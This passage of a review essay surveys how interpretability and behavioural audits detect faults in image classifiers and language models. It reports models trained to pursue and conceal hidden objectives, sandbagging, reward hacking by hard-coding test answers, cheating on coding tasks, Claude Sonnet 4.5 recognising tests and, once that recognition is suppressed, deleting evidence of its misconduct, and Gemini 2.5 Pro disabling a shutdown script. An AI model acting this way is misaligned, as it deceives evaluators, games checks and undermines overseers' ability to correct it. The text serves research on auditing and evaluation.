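Suppose people with heatmaps reject 70% of the faulty models and 40% of the sound ones, and people without heatmaps reject 50% and 20%. The heatmap group caught more faulty models, but the difference between the two rejection rates is 30 points in both groups. The heatmaps made people more likely to reject any model, without helping them tell faulty models from sound ones.

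### Four kinds of bug

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers at four points: the training images, the training labels, the finished weights, and the images given to the model in use. To corrupt the training images, they pasted every bird in a set of bird and dog photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network could tell empty skies from empty bamboo forests 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

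They made heatmaps of this network with 15 methods, including LIME and SHAP, and compared them with an ideal heatmap, the one that a network using only the background should produce. They measured the match with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 when the ideal was based on the network's heatmap for the empty background. When the ideal gave equal weight to the whole background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.08. Most of the methods therefore pointed to the planted shortcut.

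The same methods were much worse at detecting mislabeled training examples. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, which lowered test accuracy from 94% to 88%. They then compared the heatmaps for mislabeled training images with those from a network that had learned the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a person would have had trouble using the heatmaps to tell which images were mislabeled. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction, suit this task better. Orgad and colleagues cite work from 2017 that used them to find mislabeled examples and improve accuracy.

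The third fault was a trained network whose weights had been replaced with random ones, starting at the top layer. Some methods, including one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, still produced nearly the same heatmaps after the top layers had been randomized, so those heatmaps can't be a good account of how the network reaches its decision. In the last test, heatmaps of clothing images sometimes looked much the same whether the network had been trained on clothing or on something else.

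Fifty-four people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for sale. With the three heatmap methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the photographs' backgrounds. Most people noticed that the second model's heatmaps highlighted regions they didn't expect, but some still recommended it.

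Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1 for the one trained on wrong labels. But they said they rejected that model because its predictions were wrong, and hardly mentioned the heatmaps. A background shortcut is harder to catch this way because the predictions on familiar images look fine. Everyone in the study saw heatmaps, so we can't tell how people would have done without them. The subject may also have mattered, since people who know dogs can check a predicted breed themselves but might depend more on a heatmap for an X-ray.

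### Shortcuts that users don't suspect

Someone who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can test this without an explanation method, by pasting the tag onto an X-ray and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used this kind of test to confirm that their planted faults had worked. They took images that a model had not assigned to a certain class, added the planted signal, and counted how many moved into that class. They called a model faulty if more than 85% moved and sound if fewer than 10% did, whichever signal they added.

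The planted signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each paired with a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, every image of a child who had not reached puberty had the tag. The researchers also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

If a user knows about the tag and looks at tagged images, a heatmap of a faulty model should be bright over the tag. A heatmap of a sound model shouldn't be. The researchers scored both kinds against an ideal heatmap that is bright only over the tag:

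| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The faulty models' heatmaps matched the ideal, but so did those of models that ignored the tag. On the dog photographs the two were almost indistinguishable, and with the gradient method the sound model's heatmaps matched slightly better. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the tag. In the horse and COVID-19 cases, researchers were right to edit the images before drawing a conclusion. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed reliance on blur, even to someone looking for it.

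The 2022 study also tested explanations on people, this time with a control group. About half of the 200 participants had trained a model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned some of them about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. Participants saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three explanations:

- SmoothGrad, which makes heatmaps.
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the predictions for a class.
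- A ranking of the training images that most influenced the prediction.

The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that had both a warning and TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is effective when users don't know what to look for.

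Their figures allow a slightly more favorable reading. Without a warning or an explanation, people rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated it a point lower, a statistically significant difference from the control group, so these explanations did raise some doubt, though not enough to stop people from using the model. The ranking of training images lowered the sound model's rating as much as the faulty model's, so it didn't help people tell them apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support further conclusions. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general verdict, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation.

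In the trials on images, explanations worked best for finding shortcuts that people already suspected. They are needed more for shortcuts that nobody suspected, which make up most of those that testing on a random split misses.

### Auditing games

These studies are several years old and concern small image networks. Researchers have since run similar trials on language models, where the fault is usually a tendency, such as flattering users, that scores on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and others try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way its answers are scored, and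 to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found it.

That result shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams and one model are too few to compare tools, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Taylor and colleagues ran a second game, in which questioning alone was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. This is some of the best evidence that questioning alone has limits.

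Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with a software agent so that they could run many more trials. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One copy subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, another invents citations about AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Some copies learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described a model behaving this way.

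At first, many of the models revealed their planted behaviours when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers that don't reveal the behaviour. KTO also penalises answers that do, and it hid the behaviours better. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

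The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. Ten guesses is generous, since an agent could include flattery in every list of guesses. The auditor made 16 attempts at each model with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool.

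### Reading internals against asking better questions

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The three tools that raised this most don't look inside the model. In all three, a helper model writes a wide variety of prompts and the agent receives the results:

| Tool | What the target model has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Continue a piece of text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
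| User sampling | Write the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continue an answer whose first words are already written | 51.6% |

Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%. The agent often used them badly or not at all. For example, the agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

Five other tools read or changed the model's internal activations. One was a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Another was the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. The third, the logit lens, shows what the model would predict from a middle layer. The other two steered the model by adding a direction to its activations, and one of these used a direction associated with honesty.

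The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned a behaviour from documents and learned to hide it by imitation. They made little difference when models had learned the behaviour from conversations instead. On the KTO models, which hid their behaviour better, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Honesty steering did the most harm, with an overall success rate of 22.3%, because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

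The SAE helped little on average but had one clear success. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with the SAE. The SAE showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. However, two of the tools with a helper model each succeeded in 15 attempts, and the activation oracle succeeded in 14. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one. All 12 hid their behaviour by imitation, so tuning may account for part of the tools' better results on that type of model.

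In another case, the model wrote code that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A tool can show the right evidence without leading the user to the right hypothesis. Data scientists in the interview studies had the same trouble when they saw a spike in a plot and didn't know what it meant.

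Reading a model's internals sometimes helped to find a fault that the agent didn't suspect, but asking a wide range of questions helped more. This weakens the claim by Orgad and colleagues that interpretability is indispensable for checking what a model is actually trying to do, but doesn't refute it, because no kind of tool helped much with the hardest models. When a model had learned from conversations and been trained with KTO to keep quiet, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

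### A warning before the behaviour appears

An internal measurement would be more valuable if it revealed a problem that behavioural tests can't yet detect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a measurement in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied a failure, discovered by other researchers, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

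The researchers tested for this with 44 questions and counted answers that were malicious or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. They then looked for the internal cause in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations.
2. They compared each feature's average activity before and after the bad training, and kept 1,000 candidates, based on how much their activity had risen.
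3. They added each candidate's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused bad behaviour, and subtracted it from the damaged models to see whether the behaviour stopped.
4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the largest effects.

The strongest feature was named the "toxic persona" because it responded to speech by morally dubious characters. Several other features responded to sarcasm. A rise in the toxic persona feature separated the misaligned models in the study from the rest without error.

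Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad training examples to find out how early the feature would respond. Bad behaviour appeared in the 44-question test when 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. The feature's activity rose substantially when 5% of the examples were bad, while the test score for bad behaviour was still 0%.

So an internal feature can respond to harmful training data that a standard behavioural test misses. But "early" here means at a lower proportion of bad data, because each mixture was used to train a separate model. Nobody showed that the models trained on 5% bad data would have caused harm. A test with more than 44 questions might also have revealed rare bad answers.

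Reading a sample of the data would have been an easier check. At 5% bad data, a mixture contained 300 bad examples out of 6,000, and a random sample of 100 would have had about a 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one. The reader would still have had to recognise it, which is difficult when the advice is only subtly wrong. An internal measure has an advantage when nobody can judge the data or there is too much of it to read.

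A separate experiment gives better evidence that the toxic persona feature can warn of a real problem. After the researchers trained a model to cheat on coding tasks, it scored 0% on the main test's 44 questions, but the feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, related problems that the main test had missed.

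Wang and colleagues point out that their task was fairly easy, because they already knew about the bad behaviour and had questions that provoked it. They chose the feature for its link to that behaviour. When they repeated only the comparison step, with the training data instead of the test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that rose most. Someone reading through those 100 might have become suspicious, but no one has tested whether a reader would pick out the right few without knowing what had gone wrong.

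### Repairing the fault

Subtracting the toxic persona direction reduced bad behaviour in the damaged models. The researchers limited the strength of the subtraction so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Unlike a heatmap, this intervention provides good evidence that the feature helps cause the bad behaviour.

Ordinary training also repaired the model, without an SAE. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. A developer who had noticed this fault could have fixed most of it with a small amount of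 good data.

This fits Fomin's small gains from deleting suspect features and the results of AxBench, where prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering language models. Orgad and colleagues hope for "surgical" repairs that change one behaviour and leave the rest of the model alone, but acknowledge that these aren't fully practical yet. They cite a success in robotics, where influence functions identified harmful training demonstrations and a robot-learning system then reached record performance through ordinary training on only 33% of the original data.

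### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were expected to help with distribution shift, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up shortcuts than one that relies on thousands of activations that each mix several concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 datasets, with tasks such as spotting ungrammatical sentences or front-page headlines.

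For each dataset, the researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, using five standard methods such as logistic regression. They trained other probes on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes. Trying many versions of the SAE probes and reporting the best test score would have favoured SAEs, so the researchers imagined a practitioner who picks whichever probe does best on validation data and only then looks at the test score. They asked whether this practitioner does better when the options include SAE probes.

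With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and got slightly lower test scores on average. SAE probes didn't help when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison on mislabeled data, they did worse than logistic regression.

They also did worse under distribution shift, which the researchers tested on eight datasets with altered test examples, some of them translated into another language. On the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French, because it responded to the English words and not at all to the French ones. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was broader than what it detected, so a person reading the label would have expected it to work in both languages.

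Other groups found the same disadvantage in safety filters. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. They therefore gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, the AUROC was 0.838 with SAE features and 0.912 with raw activations.

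One possible reason is that SAEs often fail to recover the features a model really uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by training four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from a known set of features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well using the wrong features. Artificial activations may differ from real ones, but researchers have no list of a real model's true features to check against.

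Classification performance may also be the wrong test for a tool meant for exploration. If someone already has labels for what they want to detect, a simple probe will usually be enough. SAE features are more likely to help when nobody knows what to label, and Kantamneni and colleagues found two dataset flaws this way.

In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, one of the most useful features responded mainly to punctuation. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A classifier that relied on this difference would do well on a random split but learn little about writing style. In a standard grammar dataset, a feature for ungrammatical text kept responding to sentences labelled as correct, many of which did look wrong. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

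Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that logistic regression could reveal both flaws. When they ran the punctuation probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it too responded most to punctuation. They conclude that SAEs had no unique advantage. But they had found both flaws with SAEs first, so they knew what to look for with logistic regression. A fair comparison would give each tool to people who didn't know about the flaws and record how many they found and how long they took. The SAE feature was still considerably better than logistic regression at judging the sentences with wrong labels, probably because logistic regression had learned from those labels and the SAE had not.

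### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief training on a narrow task changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges over months of ordinary training may be spread more widely. They cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared a model's activations before and after such brief training identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. With a natural fault, there may be no clean earlier version of the model to compare.

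The way researchers plant a fault can also favour a particular tool. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and learned to hide it by imitation. Those documents described the fault in plain words, so having the models continue documents is well suited to bringing out the description. A hospital's X-ray network that relies on the scanner has no training text describing that reliance. The image trials similarly favoured heatmaps when they used tags and stripes, which occupy a definite place in the picture, but the advantage disappeared with blur.

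In other ways planted faults are harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, but a network that relies on a scanner's tag hasn't been trained to conceal this, and changing the tag will reveal it. Their auditor was also a small model with a limited budget. They expect stronger agents to make better use of the same tools, and human experts might already do so.

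Another weakness of the scoring is that it gives credit only for the planted behaviour. Llama 3.3 already had quirks of its own, and the researchers didn't remove them. If an agent had found one of these instead, the trial would have counted the attempt as a failure, even though the agent had found a real fault in a widely used model.

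## Audits of language models before release

A company about to release a language model doesn't know which faults the model has. Nobody planted them, so an auditor has no list to check findings against. An ordinary held-out score is also less informative than it was for the hospital models, because Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for a valid estimate are hard to meet. Language models train on large amounts of public text, which can include the tests. People use the same model for programming, medical questions and wedding speeches, so there is no single distribution to sample. And the estimate is useful only if the model responds to a test question as it would to the same question from a user.

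### Tests that models have seen and tests that are wrong

SWE-bench Verified became a standard test of programming ability after OpenAI released it in August 2024. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code as it was before a human programmer fixed it. The model writes its own fix, which has to pass tests the model can't see.

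By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

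The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. But the 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. So most of the remaining room for improvement was in problems that a good programmer might also fail.

OpenAI also found that some of the answers had been in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, for 15 turns each. All three could reproduce some of the human fixes or details of the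 problem descriptions. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its ID.

GPT-5 had the correct answers while it asked the questions, so it could have revealed some of them, although OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaked answers. The audit is good evidence that the models were trained on some of the problems, but it doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

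The two faults are worse together, because a flawed test can fail a model that solves the problem properly and pass one that has memorized the original fix. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, about 30% of its 731 public tasks were flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* traces the flaws to the tasks' origin in pull requests, which are changes programmers propose to a shared project. The programmers wrote the tests to check one change, often after a long discussion, so the tests may reject other good solutions. OpenAI's reviewers found such flaws by reading descriptions, tests and answers, without examining any model's activations.

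### Code that passes and code that people would accept

Code can also pass automated tests without being ready to use. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. The researchers then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The researchers estimated that a passing submission would take 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the average time the original programmers had needed for a whole task.

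In several other runs, the model found the human programmer's solution online. METR excluded these runs, but automated scoring would have counted them as successes.

METR's own staff did that review, and they may have been stricter than the projects would be. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) therefore used four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 submissions by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automated tests, and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which submissions came from people.

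The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so some of their rejections must reflect differences of taste. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's result by the human one:

adjusted score = share of problems with an accepted fix / 0.68

If maintainers accepted a model's fixes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score would therefore be 50%. Even after this correction, about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated ones, so an automated score of 60% would become an adjusted score of 36%. Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style, and others because they broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem.

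METR doesn't conclude that the models are incapable of producing acceptable work. Each model had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after getting comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

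The right score depends on who is using the model. Someone who needs a script for one afternoon may not care about style or documentation, but the maintainer of a large library has to. A hospital could in principle test an X-ray model on a random sample of next month's patients, but nobody can draw a random sample of everything people will ask a language model to do, and people who ask for the same thing may disagree about what counts as success. METR dealt with part of this problem by having the people who would have to accept the work review it. This was a better test, but expensive, and it didn't require looking inside the model.

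### A model that recognises the test

Better tests are harder to build when a model can detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports tests run before the model's release in 2025, describes 100 invented scenarios in which the model works for a company and could do something harmful, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took the harmful action in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

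Its better behaviour might therefore have been limited to tests. Discarding the scenarios in which the model made such a remark would help, but fewer than 20 would remain. Even if the model took no harmful actions in 20 scenarios, its true rate of harmful actions could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The model might also have recognised some of the remaining tests without saying so.

Anthropic's researchers looked for signs of this silent recognition. They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from the middle of the network and compared the finished model with an earlier stage of its training. The feature whose activity rose most on the 100 scenarios was one for fake or suspicious content. Features for fiction, machine-generated text and writing about AI safety also became more active on some of the tests.

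They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the researchers combined the two models' scores:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Setting α to 1 doubles the change between the two models. The amplified model identified scenarios as tests more often. In one case it identified a test that Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise some tests without its output showing it.

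### Suppressing the recognition

To find out whether recognition affected behaviour, the researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to it. Ten were SAE features, including the four that had become more active. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one pair, the researchers recorded the activations h after "The following is a fictional scenario" and after "The following is a real scenario", and took the difference:

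v = h(fictional) − h(real)

Subtracting this direction as the model works should push it towards treating the situation as real:

h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the change, which the researchers applied at every token. They then repeated the scenarios, along with two other sets of tests:

| Test | Unaltered model identified a test | Harmful actions, unaltered model | Harmful actions, with suppression |
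|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the directions in the company scenarios made the model mention tests less often. With most directions suppressed individually, the model took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8–9%.

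In one scenario, the model worked for a company that had been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and a scheduled compliance check could expose the model's misconduct. The unaltered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction that contrasted testing with ordinary conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

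Any strong disturbance might make a model behave worse, so as a control, Anthropic also disturbed the model along ten random SAE features, at the same strength as the chosen features. Mentions of testing fell less than with the chosen features, and the model took no harmful actions. This is good evidence that the chosen features had a specific effect. The control is weaker for the four directions from contrasting prompts, because the researchers didn't match their strength to that of the random features.

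Anthropic acknowledges other limits. Its researchers adjusted the strength of the intervention by trial and error to get the largest effect without making the output incoherent. The model that deleted the files didn't discuss the decision first, which is unusual, so the change may also have damaged its reasoning. A direction that seems to represent testing might also partly represent good conduct, in which case subtracting it would directly cause bad behaviour. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the contrasting prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct, but can't rule it out.

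Two further experiments bear on whether recognition matters in normal operation. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, suppressing either of two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour more than suppressing random features did. The model mostly complied with harmful instructions and didn't pursue harmful aims of its own. The researchers also examined 1,000 answers from an unaltered earlier version of the model. Among answers that didn't mention testing, the activity of the four features was only slightly better than chance at predicting which were harmful.

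### How much of the improvement was real

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives a dramatic account of the experiment. It says that Anthropic's tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, and that suppressing this awareness revealed a misbehaviour rate of roughly 8%.

Anthropic's figures support its more modest conclusion that recognising tests explains part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on some of them. With suppression, Sonnet 4.5 did only slightly better than Sonnet 4 on the company scenarios, so recognition could account for much of the improvement there. But on research sabotage it still acted harmfully in at most a few per cent of cases, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. The 8% is not a forecast for ordinary use, since it comes from an altered model in scenarios designed to tempt it.

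Outside readers could judge the model only by its behaviour. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested, according to Fortune (2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that this awareness was not the main reason for the better results, because the model also improved on some tests that look exactly like situations it could meet in real use, and it can't know that those are tests.

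Mowshowitz's argument suggests writing tests that nobody could distinguish from real work, a remedy that doesn't involve activations. Anthropic also wants more realistic tests. The DeepMind team doubts that this will be easy, because models can recognise text written by other models, which rules out most easy ways of producing scenarios. Here inspection added something that the available tests could not, though the researchers still measured its effect with a behavioural test. They changed one thing and watched the output, as with pasting a tag onto an X-ray, but they made the change inside the model because it was hard to make in the input.

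### Internal evidence in release decisions

Anthropic said its inspection of Sonnet 4.5 was, to its knowledge, the first of its kind on a leading model before release. The results informed its assessment of the model's alignment and were somewhat reassuring, because the finished model did no worse than its predecessors even when its recognition of being tested was suppressed. Anthropic decided separately how strict the model's safeguards should be, based on automated tests of the model's capabilities and comparisons with earlier models.

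Claude Haiku 4.5 often mentioned testing. Anthropic declined to publish full results for scenarios involving blackmail, murder and false accusation because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour, according to a passage of the model's system card that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. It based this judgement on the model's own remarks and on how similar the scenarios were to one another. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* lists evaluation awareness among the subjects of its alignment assessment.

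Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) describes tests of the model's behaviour in unusual and extreme scenarios. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions testing significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic says this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. How reassuring that is depends on how well Anthropic has measured those effects.

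METR's outside evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 relied on the reasoning the model wrote while it worked. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed this reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating. Reading a model's reasoning takes fewer resources than studying its activations, but it works only if the reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Sonnet 4.5 that it has no adequate test for this.

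### Pragmatic interpretability

The DeepMind team used the Sonnet 4.5 experiment to argue for a change in its field. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but it now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a larger goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, one proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model that shows it.

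The team reached this view partly because it was disappointed with SAEs. For much of 2024, it had judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with few active features. The reconstruction error was easy to compute, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The researchers say they learned far more by testing whether SAEs helped with particular tasks, such as detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful prompts. Reconstruction error had misled them much as held-out accuracy can mislead a hospital, because they didn't know how it related to their real goal.

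They also recommend trying the simplest method first, whether or not it examines the model's internals. In one of their tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) makes a similar point about Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

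### Can a proxy task fail in the same way?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the approach "quietly broken" and objects to judging interpretability by a chosen downstream metric. As with held-out accuracy, success on a proxy task shows only that a tool works on similar problems, and the problem that matters may be different.

The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. Steering has a similar problem. If researchers chose directions by how much bad behaviour they produced, they would find directions that cause bad behaviour, whether or not those directions had anything to do with recognising tests.

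The team replies that researchers should keep checking the proxy against the goal, ask how the two could diverge, try the method on different data, and replace the proxy when it stops being informative. This is sensible advice, but like a stress test, it depends on someone imagining how the proxy might fail. Nobody can directly check the proxy on models that don't exist yet. Still, without any task to succeed or fail at, researchers can spend years improving a method that turns out to be useless.

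Other critics object to the planning itself. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that open-ended curiosity often drives important science, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The team accepts that some researchers should work without a fixed task, though its members disagree about how many. But they think more people already do curiosity-driven work than its results justify, and they advise anyone exploring freely to stop after about two weeks and look for a prediction to test.

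The history of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment partly supports the critics. According to the DeepMind team, it began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic group, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research.

The best argument for continuing to seek full understanding is that researchers can build proxy tasks only for problems they already know about, whereas a complete account of how a future model works would include faults nobody had thought of. The DeepMind team agrees that SAEs are good at finding things researchers weren't looking for. But it doubts that anything close to a complete account is within reach, because SAEs still leave substantial errors and newer models do much of their work over long chains of reasoning and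 tool use. The team doesn't ask others to stop trying, and regards reverse engineering as one of several approaches that might work.

### Auditing without an answer key

Auditors can confirm a fault they find before release, for instance by suppressing a direction and watching the behaviour change, but finding no fault is much weaker evidence that the model has none. When Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with its earlier version, it found no features related to deception or secrecy, but it describes these experiments as far from airtight.

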